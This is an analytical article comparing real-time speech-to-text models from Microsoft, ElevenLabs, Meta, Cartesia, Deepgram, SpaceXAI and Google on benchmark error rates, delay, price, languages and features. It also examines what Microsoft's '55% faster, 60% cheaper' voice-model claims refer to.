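The Artificial Analysis test covers only English. It uses the English part of VoxPopuli and an English normalizer, and Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Transcribe-2 also describes the benchmark as English-only. The streaming model supports 60 languages, so its first place is not evidence of its accuracy in the other 59, and Microsoft AI gives no FLEURS score that would show it.

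A model that ranks first in one language, or even on average, may not be the best in every language. Microsoft says that its batch model, MAI-Transcribe-2, has the lowest average error rate on FLEURS. Yet in eWeek's comparison it makes about twice as many errors in Armenian as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (12.6% against 6.1%), and more errors in Afrikaans than ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 (13.1% against 10.6%). In Danish it is almost level with Gemini. A company that wants live transcription in Armenian should run its own test before choosing Microsoft's model, rather than rely on the English ranking.

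Even in English, a slightly lower word error rate doesn't mean that a model is better at the words that matter most. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 recordings of workplace speech. The recordings contain 1,482 values that software would need exactly right, such as phone numbers, file paths and command options. A language model checks whether each value can be recovered from the transcript, regardless of its formatting.

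OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates of about 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%, a difference of about 126 values. Neither model is Microsoft's, and the test didn't cover streaming. Still, if models with nearly equal word error rates can differ by 8.5 points in the values they preserve, a 0.2-point lead in word error rate is very weak evidence of whether Microsoft's model or Grok's is better with account numbers.

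The first-place result also applies only to real-time transcription. Several batch models, including Microsoft's own, have error rates below 2.5% on the same recordings. Someone who can wait until the end of a call will get a more accurate transcript from one of those.

Within these limits, the claim is well supported. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, through the same kind of connection that customers use, and half of the score comes from recordings that no developer could have trained on. Microsoft's model also returned the final transcript in about a quarter of the time that Grok's took, so its accuracy didn't depend on a long delay. A buyer who needs live English transcription for a voice agent has good reason to shortlist the model.

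### The ranking in December 2026

In early December, Microsoft AI's model page still listed the streaming model as number one, with an error rate of 2.5%. That ranking may also be out of date, because the page's batch ranking seems to be. The page lists MAI-Transcribe-2 as number two in the batch ranking, with 2.0%. *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that StepFun, a Chinese startup, took first place in that ranking on 22 September with an error rate of 1.7%. Alibaba's offline model also has 1.7%, so MAI-Transcribe-2 should be third, unless Artificial Analysis has since removed one of the two models ahead of it.

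Microsoft AI may therefore not have checked the streaming rank recently either. Artificial Analysis tends to announce new leaders, as it did for StepFun and Microsoft, and there is no known announcement of a streaming model that beats 2.5%, so MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is probably still first. When the Microsoft model launched, Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 was second at 2.7%, followed by Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe and Cartesia's Ink Preview, both at 3.1%.

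## How other real-time models trade accuracy, delay and price

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming makes the fewest errors in the ranking, but other models are faster or cheaper. Cartesia and Deepgram, which specialize in voice AI, both have models that return final transcripts sooner. Meta and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division) charge about a third as much as Microsoft.

| Model | Company | WER | Final delay | Price per 1,000 minutes | Price per hour |
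|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Microsoft | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $9.00 | $0.54 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.7% | 0.49 s | $3.33 | $0.20 |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | Meta | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $3.00 | $0.18 |
| Ink Preview | Cartesia | 3.1% | 0.11 s | not given | not given |
| Ink-2 | Cartesia | 4.0% | 0.07 s | about $4.00 | about $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | Google | 4.0% | 0.40 s | about $9.00 | about $0.54 |
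| Flux | Deepgram | 7.4% | 0.02 s | $6.50 | $0.39 |

Artificial Analysis measured all the error rates and delays. Most of them are the October figures that 李 and Le Fil IA reported when Microsoft launched the model. Gemini's delay comes from an August announcement that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, and Flux's error rate and delay come from Artificial Analysis's first results in June.

The sources also support the prices. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's comparison, which lists Microsoft and Google at $9, Flux at $6.50, and Microsoft at more than twice the price of Ink-2. The Grok price is SpaceXAI's own hourly rate, which Le Fil IA's *SpaceXAI lance Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) converts to $3.33 per 1,000 minutes.

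The Ink-2 figures are the least stable. In June, Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 3.66% and a delay of 0.09 seconds. By October, the model tested as slightly faster and less accurate. Cartesia may have changed the model, or Artificial Analysis may have used different settings.

### The frontier for accuracy and delay

A model is on the Pareto frontier if it makes fewer errors than every faster model. Flux is on it because no model is faster, and its error rate is 7.4%. Ink-2 takes 0.05 seconds longer and lowers the error rate to 4.0%. Ink Preview takes another 0.04 seconds and lowers it to 3.1%, and Microsoft's model takes 0.02 seconds more and lowers it to 2.5%.

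The other three models in the table, Muse, Gemini and Grok, are not on the frontier because they are all slower and less accurate than Microsoft's model. Deepgram's Nova-3 Realtime, which isn't in the table, had an error rate of 6.7% and a delay of 0.06 seconds in June. That would put it on the frontier between Flux and Ink-2, by a margin of 0.01 seconds.

The four models on the frontier differ in delay by only 0.11 seconds, but the slowest has an error rate two-thirds lower than the fastest. Few callers would notice that difference in delay, so most buyers should probably give accuracy more weight than speed.

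Ink Preview could easily lose its place. Microsoft's model would beat it on both measures if it became 0.03 seconds faster, and a change in server load or a data centre closer to the customer could make that much difference.

### Adding price

When price is included, a model is off the frontier only if another model is at least as good on accuracy, delay and price, and better on at least one of them. Grok and Muse both return to the frontier, Grok because the only more accurate model costs 2.7 times as much, and Muse because it is the cheapest model in the table. Ink Preview stays on the frontier whatever Cartesia charges for it, because no faster model is as accurate.

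Gemini is still not among the models with the best trade-offs. Microsoft's model costs about the same, makes fewer errors and responds sooner, and Muse is also more accurate and faster than Gemini, at a third of the price. ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 Realtime rejoins the group, but only because it is 0.02 seconds faster than Muse. It would drop out again if Ink Preview turned out to cost $6.50 or less.

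Each extra measure makes it easier for a model to get onto the frontier. Soniox's live model got about one word in eight wrong in June, but it would be on this frontier because it cost only $2 per 1,000 minutes. Six of the seven models in the table are also on it, so only Gemini is ruled out among them.

Gemini's error rate may also overstate its mistakes. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes a feature that tidies up self-corrections, such as a speaker changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" partway through a sentence. If Artificial Analysis tested the model with this feature on, and its reference transcripts keep the speaker's first attempt, every tidied sentence would count as several missing words, even though people who want clean notes would prefer it. But the feature probably doesn't explain why the live model does so much worse than Google's batch model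 (2.6% error rate), since Google advertises it for both.

The three measures also leave out features. Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages* reports that Muse offers diarization for more than 20 speakers and keyword biasing. Microsoft AI lists both features for its batch model but not for its streaming one. A pharmacy could give Muse a list of drug names, and Muse might then get fewer of them wrong than Microsoft's model, even though Muse's overall error rate is higher. DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* similarly argues that Muse's low price and the convenience of using one system instead of three are better reasons to switch to it than its accuracy. It also notes that customers can't run Muse on their own machines.

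### How Meta decides when to wait

Muse uses what Meta calls adaptive delay. According to 9to5Mac, the model varies how long it listens before it commits to each word. It waits longer for words that are hard to recognize. If a speaker says "write", for instance, the model could wait until later words rule out "right", but it could output "Wednesday" almost at once.

Meta trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns to favour those that score higher. The score involves word error rate. It presumably also penalizes delay, since otherwise the model would learn to wait as long as it could.

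Jia and colleagues' selective lookahead works on the same principle, and it delayed some words by almost three seconds even though its median delay was short. Muse's delays may vary in a similar way, but an average would not show it. Artificial Analysis averages the delays over the clips in each data set, according to its *Bestenliste für Speech-to-Text-KI-Modelle und -Anbieter*. An average of 0.16 seconds could mean a delay of 0.16 seconds every time, or 0.12 seconds nine times out of ten and 0.52 seconds the tenth time.

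Adaptive delay probably matters more for captions than for the delay Artificial Analysis measures, because the timer starts once the speaker has stopped, when there are no later words to wait for.

The newest live model from Mistral, a French AI company, takes a delay setting as one of its inputs, according to Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*. The same model can therefore run with a short delay for a phone agent or a longer one for a more careful transcript. The setting doesn't change with how hard each word is.

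### How Cartesia decides when the caller has finished

Cartesia concentrates on a different delay, the time it takes to detect that a caller has finished speaking. A simple voice agent waits for a set length of silence. A short limit makes it interrupt people who pause to think, and a long one delays every reply. Cartesia's Ink-2 can use semantic endpointing, which takes the meaning of the words into account. For example, a caller who pauses after "My account number is" clearly has more to say, while one who says "That's all, thanks" has probably finished.

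Ink-2 can also send an early signal when the caller seems to be finishing. The agent can then start preparing a reply before Ink-2 confirms that the caller has finished, and discard it if the caller keeps talking. Cartesia's *Ink* attributes the model's speed partly to software the company built to run it in live conversations.

Artificial Analysis tested Ink-2 in two modes in June. When an outside program signalled the end of speech, the final transcript arrived after 0.09 seconds. When Ink-2 detected the end itself, the transcript took 0.21 seconds and had a slightly lower error rate, 3.59%. Only the second delay includes the time needed to decide that the caller has finished. In the first mode, an agent that waits for half a second of silence before requesting the final transcript would need about 0.59 seconds.

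Semantic endpointing still makes mistakes. Cartesia's *Introducing Ink-2* reports the company's own comparison from July, in which Ink-2 and Flux each detected 97% of the points where a speaker had finished. However, only 89% of Ink-2's signals and 80% of Flux's were correct. At those rates, in a call where the customer speaks 20 times, Ink-2 would wrongly signal the end of a turn about twice and Flux about five times.

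Cartesia's product page also has an example call in which Ink-2 detects the end 10.1 seconds before Flux does. Cartesia picked the example, so it is weak evidence about typical calls. But a 10-second gap would matter far more to a caller than Flux's 0.05-second advantage in the ranking.

### A buyer who needs the fastest reply

Flux has the shortest delay, so a phone agent using it could answer fastest. In a typical call, where the customer speaks 20 times and says 750 words, Flux would save one second compared with Ink-2 and about two seconds compared with Microsoft's model. It would also make about 55 errors, compared with 30 for Ink-2 and 19 for Microsoft's model. If the extra errors made the agent ask the customer to repeat something even once, the call would lose the time saved. Flux therefore makes sense mainly for calls with very simple answers, such as "yes" or "no".

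The choice between Ink-2 and Microsoft's model depends on how the agent detects the end of speech. If the agent waits for half a second of silence, Microsoft's model would return its final transcript after 0.63 seconds. Ink-2 would take 0.21 seconds using its own end-of-speech detection, saving about eight seconds over the 20 replies. But it would get about eight more words wrong per call, and the agent would occasionally interrupt. Ink-2 is the better choice for a buyer who cares most about speed, and it costs less than half as much.

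A company that already has a good program for detecting the end of speech would gain much less from Ink-2. Microsoft's model would then add only 0.06 seconds per reply and make about a third fewer errors. Ink Preview falls between the two on both measures, but the company would need to find out its price first.

### A buyer who transcribes 100,000 hours a year

For a large buyer, small differences in price add up. At 150 words a minute, an hour of continuous speech has 9,000 words, which gives these figures:

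| Model | Cost of 100,000 hours | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Voice Transcribe | $18,000 | 279 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | $20,000 | 243 |
| Ink-2 | $24,000 | 360 |
| Flux | $39,000 | about 660 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | $54,000 | 225 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | $54,000 | 360 |

These are list prices, and a customer this large could probably negotiate. Microsoft's price is also introductory and expires at the end of 2026, so the cost of a full year is uncertain.

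Grok costs $2,000 a year more than Muse and makes 3.6 million fewer errors, or about a twentieth of a cent per error avoided. That is a good deal unless Grok's half-second delay is a problem, which it wouldn't be for a supervisor following calls on a screen.

Microsoft's model costs $34,000 more than Grok and avoids another 1.8 million errors, which works out to about two cents per error avoided. Because the published error rates are rounded, the true cost could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.8 cents. An employee who earns $20 an hour and takes five seconds to correct a word costs 2.8 cents per correction. Microsoft's model could therefore pay for itself if somebody corrected every error, but hardly anyone would proofread 100,000 hours of transcripts. Grok is the better choice for this buyer if people will mostly search or skim the text.

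Muse would better suit a buyer who needs live speaker labels. *Grok Voice Transcribe*, a product page from SpaceX's AI division under its newer name, SpaceXSI, lists speaker labelling (diarization) for Grok but doesn't specify whether it works on live audio. If the buyer can wait until each recording ends, Microsoft's batch model MAI-Transcribe-2 would cost $10,000 for the same 100,000 hours and make about 180 errors per hour.

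### Four leaders in four months

Microsoft was the fourth company to lead the streaming ranking for final transcripts in 2026.

| First place from | Model | WER | Final delay | Price per 1,000 minutes | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Cartesia Ink-2 | 3.6% | 0.21 s | about $4.00 | about 96 |
| 1 September | Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $3.00 | 17 |
| 18 September | Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 s | $3.33 | 13 |
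| 1 October | MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $9.00 | probably 65 so far |

The first date is from *Announcing AA-WER Streaming, our new benchmark measuring streaming Speech to Text models* (2026), a page on Backlist, which collects posts from X. It shows that Artificial Analysis announced the ranking on X a few days before publishing its June article.

According to Backlist, Cartesia posted that Ink-2 had debuted first for accuracy. It had, but its lead over ElevenLabs was only 0.05 points, or about 36 words in eight hours of speech. Ink-2 had the lowest error rate on only one of the three data sets, the earnings calls, and ElevenLabs was ahead on first partials.

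Cartesia also calls Ink the fastest and most accurate speech-to-text model. Neither claim fits the October ranking, in which Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Meta all had lower error rates than Ink-2. Flux already had a shorter delay in June. Cartesia could have a better case if "fastest" meant how soon an agent detects that the caller has finished, but Artificial Analysis doesn't rank models on that.

Meta was more careful and claimed first place "as of September 1, 2026". SpaceXAI took the lead less than three weeks later. *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (SpaceXAI, 2026) claims first place for accuracy among 32 streaming models and says the new model is twice as accurate as its predecessor at the same price. Grok does very well on the company's chart of accuracy against price, but the chart leaves out delay, and Grok is the slowest model in the comparison above.

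In August, Google called Gemini 3.5 Transcribe its most precise speech-to-text model yet, but didn't claim first place for the live version, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live. It said the time to a final transcript was 70% shorter than with its previous model, Chirp 3. If the new time is the live version's 0.40 seconds, Chirp 3 took about 1.3 seconds.

Microsoft is the first leader to charge much more than its rivals. Its model costs $9 per 1,000 minutes, while the three earlier leaders cost between $3 and $4. If one of them caught up on accuracy without raising its price, Microsoft would have a hard time justifying its higher price.

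The ranking grew from 32 models on 18 September to 38 on 1 October, and Mistral published details of another competitor, Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3, on 1 December. An earlier Voxtral live model had an error rate of 5.3% in June, so the new model would need to make fewer than half as many errors to overtake Microsoft's.

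## MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming against ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime

ElevenLabs released Scribe v2 Realtime in November 2025, almost eleven months before Microsoft released its own live model. On Artificial Analysis's test, Microsoft's model makes nearly a third fewer errors and takes about the same time to return a final transcript, but it costs more.

After Microsoft's launch, ElevenLabs released a successor model, Scribe v3 Live, on 9 November and cut its price for live transcription on 17 November, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a dated copy of the company's announcements. The October comparison covers only the older model at the older price.

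### Accuracy, delay and price

| | MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Scribe v2 Realtime |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Final delay | 0.13 s | 0.14 s |
| Price per 1,000 minutes on 1 October | $9.00 | $6.50 |
| Price per 1,000 minutes since 17 November | $9.00 | $3.67 |

李 reports Artificial Analysis's error rates and delays for both models. They give this difference in accuracy:

(3.6 − 2.5) / 3.6 = 31% fewer errors

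Because both rates are rounded, the true figure could be between 28% and 33%. If a customer says 750 words on a call, Scribe v2 Realtime would get about 27 wrong and Microsoft's model about 19.

Microsoft's lead over Scribe v2 Realtime is much safer than its lead over Grok. Its model would have had to do about 26 percentage points worse on one of the six earnings calls to tie with Scribe v2 Realtime, compared with five points worse to tie with Grok.

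The difference in delay is tiny:

(0.14 − 0.13) / 0.14 = 7% less delay

Rounding alone could account for the difference, since the real gap could be anything from zero to 0.02 seconds. Even at 0.02 seconds, an agent that replies 20 times in a call would save less than half a second in total.

The order may also have changed for partial transcripts. In November, ElevenLabs announced that it now sends partials as soon as the model produces them, which removes up to 100 milliseconds of delay. In June, Scribe v2 Realtime's first partial arrived 0.13 seconds after the end of speech, so it could now arrive well before Microsoft's. ElevenLabs didn't mention final transcripts in the announcement.

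For price, 24/7 Wall St. reproduces Artificial Analysis's comparison from launch day:

(9.00 − 6.50) / 6.50 = 38% more for Microsoft's model

Per hour of audio, that was $0.54 against $0.39. On 17 November, ElevenLabs lowered its live price to $0.22 per hour for every Scribe model, according to Releasebot. This comes to $3.67 per 1,000 minutes:

(9.00 − 3.67) / 3.67 = 145% more for Microsoft's model

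Microsoft's model therefore costs about two and a half times as much as ElevenLabs's for customers on self-serve and Business plans. ElevenLabs left its enterprise prices unchanged, so the gap may be smaller for large customers.

At the new price, 100,000 hours of live transcription costs $22,000 from ElevenLabs and $54,000 from Microsoft. Microsoft's model makes about 9.9 million fewer errors than Scribe v2 Realtime over those hours, so the extra $32,000 works out to a third of a cent per error avoided. That is cheap if the errors cause any trouble. But Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 avoids about 8.1 million of those errors and costs only $20,000. Its half-second delay is the main reason a buyer might prefer one of the other two.

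### Languages

Microsoft's model supports 60 languages, and Scribe v2 Realtime supports more than 90. AdTech Today's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime* (2025) lists 11 Indian languages among Scribe's, including Odia, Sindhi and Malayalam. Scribe may not support all of Microsoft's 60, so buyers would need to check for the languages they use.

ElevenLabs's headline accuracy figure covers 30 languages, about a third of those it supports, and Microsoft AI gives accuracy figures for its live model for English only. A company whose callers speak Odia, for example, has no published live error rate from either vendor.

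Both models detect the language automatically, and ElevenLabs says speakers can switch languages during a conversation. Scribe v3 Live adds a mode that writes each language in its own script. If a Hindi speaker uses an English product name, the transcript would show the Hindi in Devanagari and the name in Latin letters, which should make the name easier for software to look up.

### Features and data terms

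When ElevenLabs launched Scribe v2 Realtime, it lacked almost the same features that Microsoft's model lacks now. AdTech Today lists custom vocabulary, diarization and precise timestamps as features of the batch model, Scribe v2. ElevenLabs has since added some of them to its live service.

| Feature | MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Scribe v2 Realtime | Scribe v3 Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarization | no | not at launch | not listed |
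| Timestamps | no word-level timestamps | added after launch | yes |
| Keyword biasing | no | not at launch | up to 10,000 terms |

The keyword list is the most useful addition for a voice agent. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe also has keyword biasing, so Microsoft is behind two of its main rivals on this feature.

ElevenLabs advertises low diarization error for its batch model, Scribe v3, but doesn't list speaker labels among the features of Scribe v3 Live. Neither company seems to be the right choice for a live meeting transcript that shows who is speaking.

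Since 2 November, ElevenLabs has also offered redaction of sensitive details, such as names or card numbers, in live transcripts. According to Releasebot, the service sends a second message after each final transcript, with both the original and the redacted text. A bank could show its supervisors only the redacted text, but it would still receive the original and have to delete it.

ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2 Realtime* lists compliance with several standards and laws, including HIPAA, the US health data law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It also lists options to store data in the EU or India and a zero-retention mode for sensitive work.

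These options don't come with every plan. According to *Eleven Labs*, a page in the documentation of the meeting-recording service Recall.ai, ElevenLabs keeps data in the United States unless the customer has an enterprise plan. A German clinic that needs EU storage would therefore have to negotiate an enterprise contract, which the November price cut doesn't cover.

Microsoft sells its model through Foundry, so a company that already uses Microsoft's cloud may have suitable terms. 李 does not say where Microsoft processes the audio or how long it keeps it, so a buyer with sensitive calls should get both in writing.

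### How Scribe v2 Realtime predicts the next word

ElevenLabs attributes the model's speed and accuracy to what it calls predictive transcription. In a post on Hacker News, the company wrote that it had rebuilt the model around a new architecture that predicts the next likely word before the speaker says it. The model also predicts punctuation. ElevenLabs calls this "negative latency" because a correct prediction can be ready before the sound arrives.

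If a caller says "I'd like to cancel my", likely next words include "order", "subscription" and "appointment". If the next sound is "sub", a model that has already predicted those words can output "subscription" without the rest of the audio. A model that used sound alone might first write "sub" and correct it later, much as Amazon's model wrote "law" before it had received all of "largest".

If the caller says something unexpected, the model has to discard its prediction and follow the audio. ElevenLabs doesn't explain in its description how the model weighs the two, or whether it ever displays a word before anyone has said it. If it does, an agent could act on a wrong prediction, for example by starting to cancel a subscription.

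Prediction helps least with words such as order numbers and rare names, which matter most to many businesses. ElevenLabs' current product page, *Realtime Speech to Text API*, includes the order number EL4543490 in a sample conversation. A model can't predict those digits from the preceding word, "It's". A model that relies too much on prediction might even replace a rare name with a common word that fits the sentence better.

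Artificial Analysis found in June that Scribe v2 Realtime had the same 3.6% error rate in its first partial transcript as in its final one, so the model wasn't leaving bad guesses in the text once the speaker had stopped. But the test doesn't score text from the middle of a sentence, where the model makes its predictions.

ElevenLabs advertised a delay of under 150 milliseconds at launch, which agrees with the 0.14 seconds that Artificial Analysis measured. In a post about adding the model to its agent platform, ElevenLabs gives the delay as 30 to 80 milliseconds in one version and "under 150ms" in another. The lower figure may leave out network time. The 0.14 seconds is the better number for a comparison with Microsoft because Artificial Analysis measured both companies' models in the same way.

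### ElevenLabs's score of 93.5%

At launch, ElevenLabs reported that Scribe v2 Realtime was 93.5% accurate on FLEURS, the collection of read sentences, across 30 European and Asian languages. The Hacker News post compared it with three other models. If accuracy here means 100% minus the word error rate, as it usually does, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Implied WER |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 Realtime | 93.5% | 6.5% |
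| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini Transcribe | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 85% | 15% |

On these figures, ElevenLabs's model made about a quarter fewer errors than the next best. That was a strong result for late 2025, but ElevenLabs ran the test itself, and new competitors have appeared in the year since.

The 6.5% and Microsoft's 2.5% come from different tests. The FLEURS score is an average over 30 languages, and the harder ones raise it, while Artificial Analysis uses only English. The two companies may also have different rules for what counts as an error. A direct comparison of the two numbers would give Microsoft's model 62% fewer errors, twice the gap that Artificial Analysis found.

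Scribe v2 Realtime's error rate varied considerably with the test, from 6.5% on ElevenLabs' own to 3.6% on Artificial Analysis's. Nova-3's fell from 15% to 6.7%. Scribe's error rate was therefore 57% lower than Nova-3's on ElevenLabs' test and 46% lower on Artificial Analysis's, so the independent result supports at least the part of the launch claim that Scribe beats Nova-3.

ElevenLabs also reports that the model clearly beat all the other models on 500 difficult samples with background noise and complex information. It says the model captured what the user wanted more accurately than any competing live model on hundreds of English conversations with poor sound, varied accents and filler words, though the two tests may overlap.

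Audio like this resembles a bad phone line more than a European Parliament speech does, so the results are relevant to call centres. But ElevenLabs chose the samples, and Microsoft's model didn't exist when the test was run. No published test compares the two models on noisy calls, or in any language other than English.

### The batch comparison from September

Microsoft's best-known speed claim against ElevenLabs is about batch transcription. When Microsoft AI launched MAI-Transcribe-2 in September, it said the model was seven times faster than Scribe v2, ten times faster than OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and five times faster than Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It based these figures on Artificial Analysis's evaluations.

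Artificial Analysis measured MAI-Transcribe-2 at about 411 times real time, so a model seven times slower would run at about 59 times real time. At those speeds, an hour-long recording would take about nine seconds with Microsoft's model and a minute with ElevenLabs's. Processing a 10,000-hour archive one file at a time would take about a day with Microsoft's model and a week with ElevenLabs's.

The ratio can't apply to live transcription, where both models have to transcribe at the pace the caller speaks. A faster model can only shorten the delay after each word or sentence, and Microsoft's measured advantage in that delay is a hundredth of a second.

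Microsoft's batch model was also more accurate than ElevenLabs'. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that Scribe v2 led the batch ranking early in 2026 with an error rate of 2.3%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. MAI-Transcribe-2 had an error rate of 2.0% in September, 13% lower than Scribe v2's. Microsoft charges $0.10 per hour for batch transcription, and ElevenLabs now charges $0.20.

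So Microsoft is much faster and cheaper than ElevenLabs for recordings, but about equally fast and much more expensive for live speech.

Both companies have since replaced their batch models. ElevenLabs says Scribe v3 makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 on FLEURS across 102 languages.

### Scribe v3 Live

ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have answered Microsoft's claims directly, but it released Scribe v3 Live 39 days after Microsoft's launch. Scribe v2 Realtime remains available, but the new model has the same advertised delay of about 150 milliseconds and the same price of $0.22 per hour, so new customers have little reason to choose the older one.

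It is unclear whether Scribe v3 Live is more accurate than Microsoft's model. To draw level on Artificial Analysis's test, it would have to make 31% fewer errors than its predecessor. ElevenLabs reports a reduction of 44% on FLEURS across 73 languages, and if the same reduction applied to Artificial Analysis's recordings, the error rate would fall to about 2.0%:

3.6% × (1 − 0.44) = 2.0%

There are two reasons to doubt that it would. ElevenLabs measured what it calls semantic word error rate, which presumably ignores mistakes that don't change the meaning, so the ordinary error rate may have fallen by less. And an average over 73 languages can improve a lot through the weaker languages while English, which was probably among the strongest already, barely changes.

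ElevenLabs gives no Artificial Analysis score for Scribe v3 Live in its release notes or on its product page. It does publicize good results from Artificial Analysis. Three weeks earlier, *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) used several to promote another ElevenLabs product. ElevenLabs would probably have advertised a first place for Scribe v3 Live too, unless Artificial Analysis hadn't tested the model yet.

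On its product page, ElevenLabs calls Scribe v3 Live "the most accurate real-time STT with 150ms latency across 90+ languages". This could be true even if Microsoft's model is more accurate in English, because that model supports only 60 languages and so falls outside the description.

A buyer can cheaply test which model is more accurate on its own calls. Transcribing ten hours of audio would cost $5.40 with Microsoft's model and $2.20 with Scribe v3 Live. Most of the expense would be paying someone to write correct transcripts for comparison.

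For voice agents, Scribe v3 Live's turn prediction may matter more than its accuracy. Scribe v2 Realtime launched with a feature that splits speech wherever it detects silence. Scribe v3 Live can instead wait until the speaker seems to have finished, as Cartesia's Ink-2 does. ElevenLabs's live service also attaches a probability to partial transcripts, so developers can set how high it must be before the agent replies. Unlike Cartesia, ElevenLabs gives no figures for how often the prediction is wrong.

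Eleven Realtime, the product Kim describes, is a complete voice agent rather than a transcription model, despite having a name confusingly similar to Scribe v2 Realtime. It takes in speech and answers with speech. ElevenLabs chooses the transcription, language and voice models inside it, so a company that buys it doesn't have to choose a transcription model. Kim reports that the stronger of its two versions starts speaking after 0.57 seconds on average.

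ElevenLabs presented Scribe v3 Medical, a version of Scribe for healthcare, at its New York summit on 11 November. Murphy (2026) reports in *Building the interaction layer for AI* that the model can tell cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, but gives no error rate.

ElevenLabs is also working on a model for financial services, and in the coming months it plans to help businesses train its voice models on their own data. A hospital or bank choosing a live transcription model might reasonably wait for these, especially since Microsoft's introductory price ends at the end of December.

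## What the figures 55% faster and 60% cheaper refer to

Both percentages describe MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, the faster of the two text-to-speech models that Microsoft released on the same day as its transcription model. According to 李, Microsoft said that Flash's inference (its own computing, without network time) was 55% faster and that the model cost about 60% less than comparable models.

李 paraphrases Microsoft in Chinese, so the exact wording is uncertain. 李 doesn't specify which models count as comparable on cost and gives no baseline for speed. Published delays and prices narrow the possibilities. For speed, the best match is Eleven v4 Turbo, a voice model that ElevenLabs launched three days before Microsoft launched its own. The price figure is harder to check.

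### Two meanings of "55% faster"

Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1*, the product page for both voice models, gives the Flash model an inference delay of about 45 milliseconds. If that is 55% faster than another model, the other model's delay depends on what "faster" means:

| Meaning | Calculation | The other model's delay |
|---|---|---|
| The delay is 55% shorter | 45 / (1 − 0.55) | 100 ms |
| The speed is 1.55 times as high | 45 × 1.55 | about 70 ms |

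The second meaning is the literal one, just as a car at 155 km/h is 55% faster than a car at 100 km/h. It is also the weaker claim, because a model that is 1.55 times as fast has a delay only about 35% shorter. Over a call with 20 replies, Microsoft's model would save 1.1 seconds against a rival with a 100-millisecond delay and half a second against one with a 70-millisecond delay.

### Why the figures don't fit the transcription model

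On launch day, a live transcription model 60% cheaper than ElevenLabs's would have cost $2.60 per 1,000 minutes, but Microsoft charges $9.00. That would be 60% cheaper only if a rival charged $22.50, and the most expensive rival model 李 lists, Google's, costs about $9.

The speed figure doesn't match any rival in the October comparison either. Microsoft's live model returns its final transcript after 0.13 seconds, so a rival would need a delay of about 0.29 seconds under the first meaning or 0.20 seconds under the second. Grok and Gemini are slower than that, and the other rivals are faster.

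Microsoft found internally that live text appears about twice as fast as with the closest competitor, which is close to the 55% figure. A model with a 55% shorter delay is 2.2 times as fast, which somebody could easily round to "about twice". The 55% could therefore be roughly true of live transcription too, but no similar reasoning supports the 60%.

The numbers don't match Microsoft's batch model either, which costs half as much as ElevenLabs's and which Microsoft AI advertised as seven times faster.

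### Microsoft's own voice models as the baseline

Companies often compare a fast model with the slower one it is based on, as Microsoft did with the previous generation. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced the slower model on 2 June. The fast version followed on 23 July, according to the *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* listing on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* describes the fast version as twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2 and 32% cheaper.

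| Model | Release (2026) | Price per million characters | Inference delay | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-2 | 2 June | about $22 (implied) | not given | not given |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | 23 July | $15 | not given | 15 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 | 1 October | $22 | about 550 ms | 23 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | 1 October | $15 | about 45 ms | 23 |

The same comparison for the October models gives these results:

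(550 − 45) / 550 = 92% less delay

(22 − 15) / 22 = 32% cheaper

Neither is close to the reported figure. If Microsoft was comparing the Flash model with MAI-Voice-2.1, it would also have had no reason to advertise 55%, since the real difference is much larger.

The older Flash model can't be the baseline for price, because it costs the same $15. It could be the baseline for speed, since 李's verb, 提升 ("to raise" or "improve"), suits an upgrade to an existing product. If it is, the old Flash model would have had a delay of 100 or 70 milliseconds. MAI-Voice-2 was half as fast, so its delay would have been about 200 or 140 milliseconds, and MAI-Voice-2.1 would be roughly three or four times slower than the model it followed.

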